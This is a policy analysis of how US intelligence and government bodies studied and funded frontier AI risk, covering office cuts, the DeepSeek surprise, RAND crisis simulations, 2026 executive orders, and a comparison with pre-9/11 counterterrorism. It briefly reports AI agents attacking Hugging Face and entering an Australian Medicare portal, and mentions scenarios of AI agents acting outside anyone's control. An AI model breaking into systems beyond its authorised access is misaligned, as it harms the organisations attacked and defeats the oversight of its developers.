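| CIA Transnational and Technology Mission Center | 2021 | Foreign technology, economic security and other global issues |
| ODNI Office of Economic Security and Emerging Technology | By early 2025 | Coordination on technology and economic competition |
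| NSA AI Security Center | 2023 | Protecting AI systems, and testing models' hacking abilities |
| National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department | 2000 | Testing whether models reveal nuclear weapons knowledge, with help from the national laboratories |
| Homeland Security's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office | 2018 | Advice on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats |

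The number of staff in an intelligence office is usually secret. Homeland Security did announce in 2024 that it would hire 50 AI specialists for an "AI Corps", but their job was mainly to help the department use AI. Even a headcount for every office in the table would be hard to interpret, because most of the offices also work on subjects unrelated to AI.

General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, announced the AI Security Center in September 2023. It began as part of the agency's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with private companies. The new centre's first task was to help the military, the intelligence agencies and defence contractors adopt AI without letting foreign hackers steal or manipulate it. In April 2024 it published advice on deploying AI systems securely, written with partner agencies from several countries.

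In October 2024, President Biden gave the centre a second task in a national security memorandum. It had about four months to develop a way to test, quickly and in secret, whether AI models could help with cyberattacks. Twenty months later, in June 2026, an executive order from President Trump asked the NSA and other bodies for such tests again. This raises the question of what the NSA had built in the meantime. Neglect would be the explanation if it never finished the first set of tests, perhaps because priorities changed with the new administration. But it may have had working tests that became too easy for newer models, which would show only how fast AI was developing.

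The Energy Department's laboratories design nuclear weapons, so their staff can tell whether a model's answer about a bomb is correct and discuss it with colleagues who have the same clearances. A technology company cannot easily match this. The National Nuclear Security Administration began assessing Anthropic's models in 2024, and the two organisations later built an automatic filter that separated worrying nuclear questions from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in early tests. This is a useful result, but a filter this accurate would still make many mistakes when screening millions of mostly harmless conversations.

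These duties overlap but leave a gap. The CIA studies foreigners, the NSA handles the hacking tests, and Energy and Homeland Security cover weapons of mass destruction. No office in the table was founded mainly to study an AI system that escapes its developer's control. An analyst at any of them could take up the question, but only alongside the office's main work.

Most frontier developers are American companies, and American law restricts what intelligence agencies may collect about Americans. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article, says analysts must go through burdensome procedures even to contact people in American industry, because the agencies treat such contact as "foreign intelligence collection". The rules protect people from domestic spying, so the case for loosening them is less simple than the article suggests. Still,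 they could leave an agency better informed about a laboratory in Hangzhou than about one in San Francisco.

The national security think tank CNAS (2025) warned that technical expertise in advanced AI was concentrated in a few companies while the government was "playing catch-up". AEI's *America is improvising its way through AI governance* recommends closer work between the laboratories and the intelligence agencies, so that officials have "genuine visibility" into what is coming. Both arguments are consistent with the information gap between the companies and the government, but better access, like disclosure laws, would help only an agency whose staff could use the information.

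The president's views matter too, because he helps choose the top tier of intelligence priorities. In *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, Sanger and Volz report that a journalist asked Trump in September 2026 whether he had any concerns about AI causing human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he replied, adding that he was concerned about what would happen if the United States did not win in AI. This is good evidence that he had heard of the danger and ranked it below competition with China. He may still have taken other AI risks seriously, since he had ordered the classified hacking tests three months earlier.

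### The cuts of 2025

In August 2025 Gabbard announced that she would cut ODNI by more than 40% by the end of September and save over $700 million a year. She called the office "bloated and inefficient" and accused parts of the intelligence community of leaking secrets and using intelligence for political purposes. The plan moved the main functions of several centres into other parts of ODNI. One dealt with cyber threats and another with weapons proliferation and biosecurity, areas where AI could do serious harm.

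Gabbard also closed the Strategic Futures Group, the team in the National Intelligence Council that wrote the *Global Trends* reports. The Council had published these roughly every four years since 1997, usually covering the next 15 to 20 years. Her office said that a draft of the 2025 edition violated professional analytic standards and promoted a political agenda at odds with the president's priorities. Outsiders cannot judge this accusation because the office did not publish the draft.

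The group's 2021 report, *Global Trends 2040*, named "runaway AI" as a possible existential threat alongside engineered pandemics and nuclear war. It added that such events are hard to forecast and expensive to prepare for, but that planning ahead can still help. This government warning about loss of control came five years before the two sentences in the 2026 threat assessment. But a warning about 2040 does not require anyone to act this year, and there is little sign that this one led to new posts.

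Gabbard had some reasonable arguments for a smaller office. Congress created ODNI after the September 11 attacks to coordinate the other agencies, and lawmakers from both parties had complained that it had grown too large. If two offices write similar papers on cyber threats, merging them could free analysts for neglected subjects. But ODNI presented the cuts as savings for taxpayers, not as a way to move staff to long-range work.

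Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, agreed that ODNI needed reform but said he did not trust Gabbard to do it, citing what he called her record of politicising intelligence. In May she had dismissed the National Intelligence Council's acting chairman and his deputy after the Council produced an assessment about Venezuela that undercut one of the president's claims. The deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof, had previously led the Strategic Futures Group. Gabbard's supporters said she was removing officials who had politicised intelligence, while her critics said analysts would learn from the dismissals to avoid unwelcome conclusions. If the critics are right, analysts could also become reluctant to warn about AI, since a forecaster who expected great harm from American models would be contradicting a president who wanted to build them faster.

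Gabbard's closure of the group looks more like a deliberate choice than the result of more urgent demands. No crisis drew its staff away, and she gave her reasons in public. Those reasons concerned the quality and politics of one report. She could have ordered a new draft or replaced the authors, so closing the group suggests that she did not much value a permanent team for long-range forecasts. Other analysts at the Council may still do such work without publishing it.

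In *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (Federal News Network, 2026), Mary Ellen Callahan, who led Homeland Security's office on weapons of mass destruction under Biden, calls on the government to start rebuilding its expertise now. Her old department's recent history gives some support to her view. In January 2025 it dismissed the members of its advisory committees, including a board of company leaders and researchers on AI safety and security. The administration later proposed closing Callahan's former office and moving its duties elsewhere in the department. In 2024 that office had produced the government's main public report on how AI might help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

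But closing an office does not prove that its expertise has gone. Some specialists will have moved with their duties and others will have left for companies or universities, but neither group has been publicly counted. The same administration also asked Congress for 34 new AI posts at CAISI. Callahan knows the work well, but she is not a neutral judge because she used to head an office marked for closure. The evidence supports her claim that Washington has weakened particular institutions that studied AI's dangers, but it is not yet enough to estimate how much expertise the government as a whole has lost.

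### The surprise over DeepSeek

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, released its V3 model on 26 December 2024 and its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 could work through problems in steps before answering, and DeepSeek claimed that it matched or beat OpenAI's o1 on several tests. On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, as investors wondered whether advanced AI would need fewer chips than they had assumed. The Cipher Brief reports that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise.

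Much was public before then. Chinese media had profiled DeepSeek as early as 2023, describing its large new office and its ambition to build AI as capable as a human. The American research firm SemiAnalysis had written about its models several times. In May 2024 an earlier DeepSeek model started a price war among Chinese AI companies because it was so cheap to use. The city of Hangzhou was offering developers up to 250 million yuan a year, about $34 million, towards computing costs. Some Pentagon employees had reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot by the autumn.

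DeepSeek itself published the cost figure that later caused so much alarm. Its technical report on V3 said training took 2.788 million hours of chip time, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The report stated that this excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries and the cost of buying the chips.

A lack of intelligence collection explains little of the surprise over DeepSeek. Spies could have helped establish details such as how many advanced chips the company owned, how it had obtained them and when it would release R1. But anyone could have learned from public sources that a capable Chinese laboratory was training models cheaply.

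To interpret the $5.576 million that DeepSeek said it had spent training V3, a reader had to know what a training run was and how quickly such costs were already falling. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that V3's cost was roughly in line with the existing trend. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so he had an interest in playing down its achievement, but an agency with good engineers could have checked his argument in a few days. An agency without them could only report that a Chinese company claimed to have trained a model for a surprisingly small sum.

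Limited attention probably mattered as well. Investors had a month to read the V3 report before Nvidia's shares collapsed, and they missed its significance even though they stood to lose a lot of money, so it is not very surprising that busy officials missed it too. DeepSeek released R1 on the day of Trump's inauguration, when one group of senior officials was leaving and the next had barely started. Officials who received a warning that week would have had to deal with it alongside everything else in the handover.

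The Cipher Brief infers from the officials' surprise that the agencies had not gone beyond initial research. This is possible, but the article also acknowledges that much of the agencies' work is secret. Analysts may have written an accurate paper that senior officials never read, or read and forgot. If so, that would suggest the kind of failure Richard Betts found among leaders. If there was no such paper, that would suggest managers had assigned too few analysts to Chinese AI or had them study other companies.

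Hindsight also makes the clues look more informative than they were. Suppose, using invented numbers, that China had 100 AI developers and two were about to produce a model that mattered. Both had flattering press coverage, a large office and subsidies from their city, but so did 30 of the others. An analyst who flagged every company with these signs would have flagged 32, of which only about 6% deserved the attention. Testing each company's latest model would have narrowed the list far more effectively, but that requires people who can run the tests.

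The public assessments changed little after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. In March, ODNI noted the rapid emergence of many Chinese models, but the China chapter did not name DeepSeek and repeated, word for word, a sentence from 2024 about Chinese firms leading in voice recognition, image recognition and surveillance. The classified version may have been more up to date.

The case is better evidence of how the agencies follow foreign competition than of how they assess AI risk. Officials were alarmed because a Chinese company had nearly caught up with American ones, and few of them asked at first whether its models were safe. An agency could respond by watching Chinese laboratories more closely and still have nobody studying how people could misuse the models.

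### Simulated crises at RAND

RAND, a research organisation that often works for the American government, has tried to find out what leaders would want to know in an AI crisis. Its researchers simulated meetings of the National Security Council, in which participants played senior officials and had to agree on a response. They ran one scenario, *Two Moonshots*, six times and another, *Robot Insurgency*, four times.

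*Two Moonshots* concerns a race between the United States and China to build AI that can match people across most intellectual work. The right response depends partly on how close the Chinese programme is to success. American leaders have time to test their own systems carefully if it is two years behind, but may feel too rushed to do so if the gap is only two months. An intelligence agency would need both secret sources and engineers to estimate the gap.

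In *Robot Insurgency*, cyberattacks cause physical damage in the United States, and at first nobody knows who is responsible. Participants wanted intelligence on who the attacker was, because their options depended on the answer. The government can threaten a foreign state or arrest a criminal gang, but neither works on AI agents acting without anyone's orders. Blaming a foreign state by mistake could start a war. To give leaders an answer within hours, intelligence agencies would need people who already knew how such AI agents behave and could quickly get data from the companies that built them.

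Role-play is useful for finding questions planners have overlooked, but it is weak evidence of what a real president would do. The participants knew they were in an exercise about AI, and nobody would die if they chose badly. There were also few runs. Even if all four *Robot Insurgency* groups had made the same request, that result would, by a standard calculation, be consistent with as few as about 40% of similar groups making it. The groups also worked from the same script, so they were likely to ask about whatever it left uncertain.

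The exercises have a more serious limitation as evidence about low investment. All the participants had set aside time for AI, and nobody interrupted them with news from Ukraine or asked which terrorism analysts should lose their jobs to fund the new AI team. RAND could therefore study what leaders would ask once they were focused on AI, but not how to get them to focus on it.

### The Pentagon's steering committee

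Congress has used legislation to try to make senior defence officials pay attention to advanced AI. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are supposed to jointly lead it. The committee must examine where advanced AI is heading, including systems that could match human abilities across most tasks, and what rival countries are doing. It must also propose how the Pentagon should evaluate such systems, use them and control their risks.

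The committee's job therefore combines using AI with studying its dangers. Its members could spend most of their meetings on how to buy better systems and still claim to be meeting the law's requirements. The act authorises the work but doesn't guarantee funding for staff, and the two leaders are among the busiest officials in Washington. The committee's work will depend heavily on whether they give it its own analysts or borrow them from offices that are busy with current wars.

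The deadline for setting up the committee has passed, but the Pentagon sometimes misses such deadlines, and a committee can formally exist for months before it does any work. The report on its long-range study is due to Congress by 31 January 2027 and should give the first good indication of how seriously the Pentagon has taken the task. The requirement for the committee expires at the end of 2027, so the Pentagon could close it less than a year after the report is due.

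## What changed after the AI incidents of 2026

When Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up a steering committee in December 2025, the danger from frontier AI was still mostly a forecast. Governments learned much more about it between April and September 2026. If a lack of information had been holding back investment, staff and funding should have started moving to risk assessment soon afterwards.

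### What governments learned

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. AISI's tests showed how well the model could attack a network when told to, but not how such systems would behave on their own.

OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI disclosed its part on the 21st. The attack gave governments evidence of how agents can behave outside a simulation.

A disclosure in September revealed that an OpenAI agent had entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, before the attack on Hugging Face. Officials who spent the summer deciding how worried to be did not know about this relevant case, unless someone had told them privately. More analysts would not have closed this information gap unless they had access to the company's records.

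### Who decided on the models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls, which normally restrict the transfer of technology to foreigners, on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The resulting block lasted nearly three weeks. The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer reports that CAISI had only a peripheral role in these decisions.

Commerce formally blocked the Anthropic models, but according to Transformer, the decision resulted from a struggle between people with access to the president. They included chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, several business leaders, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's first AI adviser. Lutnick, whose department issued the controls, apparently had less influence.

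Transformer also cites a Politico list of seven officials who discussed the White House's first response to Mythos: Bessent, Lutnick, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, a Commerce under secretary and three White House aides. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, was not on the list, though he held technical meetings with Anthropic and the administration the following Monday. Bessent and Wiles pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council pushed for terms easier on industry, which was closer to Sacks's position.

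For a few weeks, some of the busiest officials in Washington committed some of their scarce time to frontier AI. But a Treasury Secretary who spends a week on one model soon has to return to taxes and debt, and officials have to find time again when the next model arrives.

### The June executive order

President Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June, eight weeks after the Mythos announcement. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, he had planned to sign a version on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly because Sacks had raised concerns.

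BGR calls the final order a scaled-back version of the May draft. The clearest cut was to the time government testers get with a new model before its developer passes it to outside partners. Earlier drafts allowed 90 days and the final order allows 30, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that industry representatives had argued the longer period would slow product releases.

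According to Lawfare's editor's note to *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026), the signed text is nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May. Officials may have made the main cuts before that draft leaked, in which case the twelve-day delay changed little. It is also possible that the two texts differ mainly in a few important numbers.

The shorter review needs fewer testers only because each model gets a third as much work. Suppose developers submit 20 models a year and six testers work on each one. The average number of models under review equals the number submitted each year multiplied by the length of a review in years, which is about 1.6 for a 30-day review and 4.9 for a 90-day review. The government would therefore need about 10 testers on average for the shorter review and 30 for the longer one. Doing 90 days' work in 30 would take 18 testers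 per model, which would bring the average back to 30. Companies often release models within days of each other, so a real testing team would also need spare capacity.

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives the main roles to three bodies.

| Body | Main task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Form a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs | 2 July |
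| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security | Issue binding instructions for defending civilian government networks, and help bodies such as rural hospitals and community banks to get defensive tools | 2 July |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Decide which models are dangerous enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models" | 1 August |

All three also share responsibility for a classified testing process and the voluntary arrangement under which companies would submit models. They must consult NIST, but the order does not mention CAISI. Senator Budd, who wanted CAISI to keep publishing, argued that the administration should let the NSA and CAISI work together. Transformer reports that CAISI was later expected to play a "crucial" part in voluntary standards for models, so its exclusion may have been less complete than the order suggests.

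The order also says that companies do not need permission to release a model, but in the same month the administration used export controls to block two models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that Congress consider how the government's treatment of Anthropic affects companies' willingness to comply. Companies might fear that if they volunteer an alarming model for testing, the results will be used against them. If so, the block could make it harder for the government to get information from them.

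### Duties without a budget

The June order applies only "subject to the availability of appropriations". It gave the White House budget office 30 days to find out whether any existing grant programmes had money for research on using AI to detect software flaws. It also required the federal personnel office to expand a route for hiring cybersecurity specialists. This was the closest the order came to creating new posts, and the recruits would not necessarily study frontier AI.

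The Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, noted in July that the order relied on existing appropriations and that Treasury had made no specific request for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. The missing request is weak evidence of neglect, because the White House prepared the 2027 request before the order created the clearinghouse. But Treasury still had to find staff to coordinate repairs to software flaws within existing funds. CISA had the same problem with its new services for states and local authorities.

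Three days later, on 5 June, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which mainly aims to speed up the use of AI in national security but also gave the NSA more work. According to the Congressional Research Service, the memorandum directs the Director of National Intelligence, the NSA's AI Security Center and others to help companies protect data centres and advanced AI. This help may include joint testing. The AI Security Center was already helping the armed forces adopt AI and developing hacking tests, so helping companies added to the demands on its time. How much other work this displaced is secret, as is any money the NSA moved to the centre.

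Some of the order's deadlines are easier to check than others. Gold Eagle, a programme that appeared in July to coordinate reports of security flaws, has much the same purpose as Treasury's clearinghouse, which suggests that officials acted on that task quickly. The hacking tests are classified, so the government could have met the August deadline without announcing it.

### From the July attack to the September accord

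By August, when members of Congress began asking about CAISI's halt to publication, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). OpenAI's own agents had attacked Hugging Face weeks earlier. The company may have wanted competent testers, or it may have preferred a small centre it knew to the stricter regulator that Congress might otherwise create.

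The White House chose to rely mainly on the companies. On 29 September, 70 days after OpenAI's disclosure, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, one page of voluntary commitments. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists the four layers of protection that companies should have: internal controls that watch for dangerous capabilities and stop models from hacking into systems, an internal team to check that those controls work, an independent outside auditor, and board oversight.

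The law firm Crowell & Moring thinks the White House moved from government scrutiny of models to industry self-policing between June and September. Both arrangements were voluntary, so the change was smaller than that description suggests. But the June order needed government employees who could test models, whereas the accord leaves most of the checking to auditors hired by the companies. If leaders believed these auditors would do the work well enough, they had a reason not to pay for more government testers.

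An outside auditor can see internal records that CAISI would have to request, and companies can pay enough to attract good engineers. But an auditor depends on the company for future business, and a government that wants to check an auditor's conclusions needs its own specialists. Scott Kupor, who directs the federal personnel office, seemed to accept this in October. "We're not just going to sit around and wait for the companies", he told CNBC, as reported in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He said officials should be able to verify that companies had complied, but did not say who would do it.

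On the day of the accord, Trump signed another order requiring federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", so CAISI became CAISSI. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* describes the technology's new name as an attempt to improve the public's view of it.

Australia responded with a hearing after the agent entered its Medicare portal. A hearing can establish what happened and who knew about it, but it does not by itself give any agency more testers.

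### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force answers to Trump and Wiles, and that its chairman is Jay Clayton, who had succeeded Tulsi Gabbard as Director of National Intelligence.

Clayton's three deputies are Kupor; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* lists Vice President Vance, the defence secretary, Bessent and Wiles among the other members. Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, are outside participants. The members can get the attention of any department, but nearly all already run large organisations.

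The task force must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, writes that this period began when members adopted their charter at their first meeting, on 15 October, so the report is due on 12 February 2027. The task force also asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology to study AI risk. Sacks, the council's co-chair, will lead the study. His objections had reportedly delayed the June order, so critics may expect him to play down the danger. But the administration would find it hard to dismiss his study if it found that the risks were serious.

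The task force divided its work among three committees, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Michael's committee will develop ways for companies to warn the government about breaches and other failures. Kupor's covers critical infrastructure, and Ferguson's covers law enforcement. Clayton and Cairncross lead a separate group on carrying out the accord.

Michael's task is the most likely to produce information that governments lacked during the summer. A reliable warning system could have told Australian officials about the Medicare portal long before September. The charter goes further and proposes considering whether the law should require companies to report such incidents, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. But the White House said members did not discuss any new laws or rules at the first meeting, according to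 NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

Other departments followed the White House. On 13 October, the Attorney General issued a memorandum setting up a Justice Department task force to coordinate prosecutions involving AI and liaise with Clayton's force. It took over the staff and open cases of an AI task force that the department had announced in January, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. Much of the change was therefore a merger under another name, and counting new bodies would overstate the growth. The new group may still be useful because it can stop two prosecutors' offices from investigating the same case, but it was not set up to find out what frontier models can do.

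On 3 December the task force's leaders and the companies agreed deadlines for four of the accord's main goals. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, reports that companies have until the end of the month to hire outside auditors. If they meet that deadline, they will have hired people to check compliance about three months after the accord was signed.

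### How long each response took

The table counts the days from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April and from OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July. It leaves out the decisions on individual models.

| Response | Date | Days from Mythos | Days from OpenAI's disclosure | Staff or money attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | 2 June | 56 | Before it | Existing appropriations, and a wider hiring route for cybersecurity staff |
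| White House accord | 29 September | 175 | 70 | Auditors hired by companies |
| Super Intelligence Force announced | 4 October | 180 | 75 | Serving officials and outside participants |
| Justice Department task force | 13 October | 189 | 84 | Staff of the earlier task force |
| Science advisers' study requested | 15 October | 191 | 86 | Members of an existing council |
| Britain's extra £120 million for AISI | 24 October | 200 | 95 | New money |
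| US deadlines for the accord | 3 December | 240 | 135 | Auditors hired by companies |

American leaders issued an order within two months and set up a task force within six. But on 8 November, seven months after the Mythos announcement, CAISI's allocation was still $10 million a year, and by mid-November Congress had not settled the 2027 budget. Only the British entry includes new public money for frontier AI testing.

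The comparison with Britain is a little unfair to the Americans, who needed either Congress's agreement or money from another account. The date of the British announcement also does not show when ministers decided. They may have wanted to expand AISI before the summer and waited for a suitable occasion.

The White House's 2027 budget request of $27 million for CAISI would nearly triple the centre's appropriation, but officials prepared it before Mythos. If Congress approves that amount, it would not by itself show that the incidents of 2026 led to more funding. A sum well above $27 million would be better evidence, as would a decision to use existing funds sooner, since that would not have to wait for the annual budget.

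### Facts and urgency arrived together

Leaders learn something about AI from a cyberattack by AI agents, but the attack also brings news coverage. Some leaders might act because they now understand the danger, while others who already understood it might act because voters have started asking questions. Both groups would probably announce a task force, so the speed of the announcement is weak evidence of what had been stopping them.

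Money is a somewhat better guide. Suppose, with invented numbers, that leaders who had lacked information would have found extra money for testing within seven months 40% of the time, because budgets are slow, while leaders who mainly wanted to be seen to respond would have found it 10% of the time. The chance of finding no money would then be 60% in the first case and 90% in the second. Someone who began with even odds should now put a 60% chance on the second explanation. That shift is small, and a secret transfer to the NSA could reverse it.

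The events of 2026 also differed in how much information they provided and how much urgency they created. Mythos Preview provided important information about AI hacking ability before the public had seen agents break into a real organisation, and the June order followed. This suggests that information had some effect without a disaster. But that effect is hard to isolate, because Anthropic's announcement also alarmed people, and the June dispute over its models involved the administration's quarrel with the company.

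Leaders also changed what they chose to study. The June order covers networks, software flaws and criminals who use AI, but does not direct anyone to investigate an AI system that acts against its developer's wishes. In October the force asked the science advisers to examine "model control and accountability" as well as cybersecurity and biological risks. An attack by OpenAI agents and the news about Medicare came between the order and this request, and probably changed the questions leaders asked, even if existing staff still had to answer them.

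The approaching congressional elections on 3 November make it harder to tell how far the incidents drove the government's response this autumn. Trump signed the accord five weeks before the vote. NDTV reports that AI had become a volatile campaign issue, partly because people blamed data centres for higher electricity bills and feared for their jobs. In a Quinnipiac University poll cited by Hindustan Times, 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails on AI and 73% would oppose a data centre in their community. So the White House might have wanted a visible response to AI in September even if no agent had attacked anyone. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, similarly asked whether the force would produce concrete protections or was an exercise in public relations.

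Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that legislation sometimes comes in short bursts. Jones and Baumgartner found a similar pattern in federal budgets. The American response included a burst of activity but had not sharply increased CAISI's budget by mid-November.

### Earlier warnings

The American government had considered many of these dangers before 2026. President Biden signed a broad executive order on safe AI in October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Congressional Research Service notes that some tasks in the June 2026 order resemble those in Biden's. The government therefore dropped some of this work and started similar work about sixteen months later.

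Biden's officials also reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. In October 2024, they asked the NSA for classified tests of models' hacking abilities. They therefore knew that a model might be good at hacking before the attack on Hugging Face. The intelligence agencies' March 2026 threat assessment, published under Trump, also warned about autonomous AI.

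A lack of information is therefore a poor explanation for why the subject had so little money before April. It is fair to object that the early warnings were guesses, while Mythos and the July attack were facts. A leader has more reason to spend money after their own experts have watched a model break into networks than after hearing that one might one day do so. Trump also had reasons for rescinding Biden's order that had little to do with the size of the risk, such as his dislike of regulation.

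Officials could have used the early warnings to start hiring engineers and building tests, which is slow work, before they had to judge Mythos. The administration also reduced what outsiders could learn as the evidence grew stronger. Transformer reported that in May the Commerce Department removed a section on CAISI's agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation. In June, CAISI stopped publishing assessments.

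### An intelligence director with another job

Clayton became Director of National Intelligence on 3 August (Financial Express, *Who is Jay Clayton?*), two months before Trump also gave him responsibility for AI. He is the president's main intelligence adviser, and a crisis abroad can take up his day. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the new assignment extends to domestic technology and economic policy, which an intelligence director does not normally handle.

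The appointment could still make frontier AI a much higher priority. Clayton sees the president regularly, which CAISI's directors did not. He can change most intelligence priorities, and he oversees the National Intelligence Program. If he wants to know how close a Chinese laboratory is to matching Mythos, he can ask agencies to find out. A full-time adviser with a small office might spend months asking Clayton's staff for the same help.

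The chairman's time is the obvious limit. If he worked 60 hours a week and spent a tenth of them on AI, the force would get about 100 hours from him before its report was due. That might be enough to settle disputes between departments if other people did the research. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence would be a natural place to find them, but Gabbard had planned deep cuts there and closed its long-range forecasting group. If analysts moved from other subjects to help with the report, urgent AI work would be displacing other work, the reverse of the usual pattern.

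Clayton's views also affect what a higher priority would mean. He told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", and in September he rejected a pause in developing more advanced models. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that he compared AI to aviation, where he said the country had promoted both the industry and safety. The comparison supports a larger role for government testers than his other remarks do, because aviation safety relies on permanent inspectors and accident investigators. But if Clayton cares most about staying ahead of China, he could put many more analysts on AI without assigning any to the dangers of American models.

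Kupor may have more influence than Clayton over how many people test frontier AI, because Kupor's office can relax the hiring and pay rules that hamper CAISI. He could do so without waiting for the February report, although CAISI would still need money for the salaries.

The charter allows the White House to extend the force beyond 120 days or transfer its functions to an agency. Representative Lori Trahan objected that the force had no lasting strategy authorised by Congress. An extension would keep senior officials involved, but the work would depend on how much time they had for it. A permanent agency could hire its own specialists. But if the White House gave the force's functions to CAISI without a larger appropriation, the centre's few dozen employees would have even more work.

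## Terrorism before September 2001

Outsiders can learn a lot about how many people the American intelligence agencies had working on al-Qaeda before it killed almost 3,000 people on 11 September 2001, because two inquiries obtained staffing, budget and warning records. The agencies still keep such records secret for frontier AI. The House and Senate intelligence committees ran a Joint Inquiry in 2002. The 9/11 Commission, an independent panel with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, reported in 2004.

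The records have gaps. The Joint Inquiry's *Counterterrorism Resources* explains that agencies budgeted for capabilities, such as satellites and field officers, and often did not know how much of each they used for counterterrorism. The White House also claimed executive privilege over budget requests that agencies had made before the president's budget went to Congress, so the inquiry could not fully establish who had refused which requests. Inquiries rarely examine threats that agencies neglect without harm, so this case can show how neglect came about, but not how often neglect turns out to be a mistake.

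### What the agencies knew

US intelligence agencies give their joint view of a major question in a National Intelligence Estimate. According to *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's final report, the agencies predicted in a July 1995 estimate that loose, temporary groups would carry out terrorist attacks inside the United States, and listed Wall Street, the White House and civil aviation among the vulnerable targets. Over the next two years they learned that Osama bin Laden headed an organisation with its own commanders and its own list of targets. The 1997 update left this out. It mentioned Bin Laden in three sentences over six pages and did not name al-Qaeda. The agencies completed no other national estimate on terrorism before the September 2001 attacks.

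Analysts still wrote good papers on particular subjects, such as Bin Laden's political ideas and command structure. Senior officials also received many short articles in their morning briefings, including one in August 2001 headed "Bin Ladin Determined to Strike in the US". John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, told the Commission that this work was worth far more than a new estimate would have been.

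None of these papers settled how large the threat was. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, wrote a week before the attacks that one school of thought regarded al-Qaeda as a nuisance that killed about 20 Americans every 18 to 24 months. That is 10 to 13 deaths a year, and on that view existing policy might have been proportionate. But if, hypothetically, there was also a 1% chance each year of an attack that killed 3,000 people, that would add 30 expected deaths a year, more than double the toll from ordinary attacks. The decision therefore depended on the risk of an unlikely attack, which officials could not judge from past attacks alone. The Commission found that nobody forced a government-wide debate about it.

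Some experts had considered the possibility of a catastrophic attack and discounted it. A few months before September 2001, the man who had been head of analysis at the CIA's Counterterrorist Center until 1999 wrote that it would be a mistake to redefine counterterrorism around catastrophic attacks, because they accounted for little of the terrorism the United States was likely to face. Even Clarke, when he asked officials to imagine the day after an attack, wrote of hundreds of dead Americans rather than thousands.

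### The declaration of war

George Tenet, who ran the CIA and nominally led the other intelligence agencies, sent a memorandum on 4 December 1998, four months after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa. "We are at war," he wrote. "I want no resources or people spared in this effort."

Tenet addressed the memorandum to several CIA officials and to his deputy for the wider intelligence community. The deputy removed the passages on covert action and faxed the rest to the heads of the main agencies. The director of the National Security Agency thought it applied only to the CIA. CIA officials thought it was meant for the other agencies, since they believed they were already doing all they could. The 9/11 Commission concluded that the memorandum had little overall effect.

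A CIA official who managed resources for the agency's spies told the Joint Inquiry that there was some attempt to protect counterterrorism afterwards, but no change in training and no significant increase in staff at the Counterterrorist Center. The number of CIA personnel working on al-Qaeda almost doubled between the embassy bombings and September 2001, but from a low base. One officer said that when managers rejected her unit's appeals for more staff, she was told that people would have to die first.

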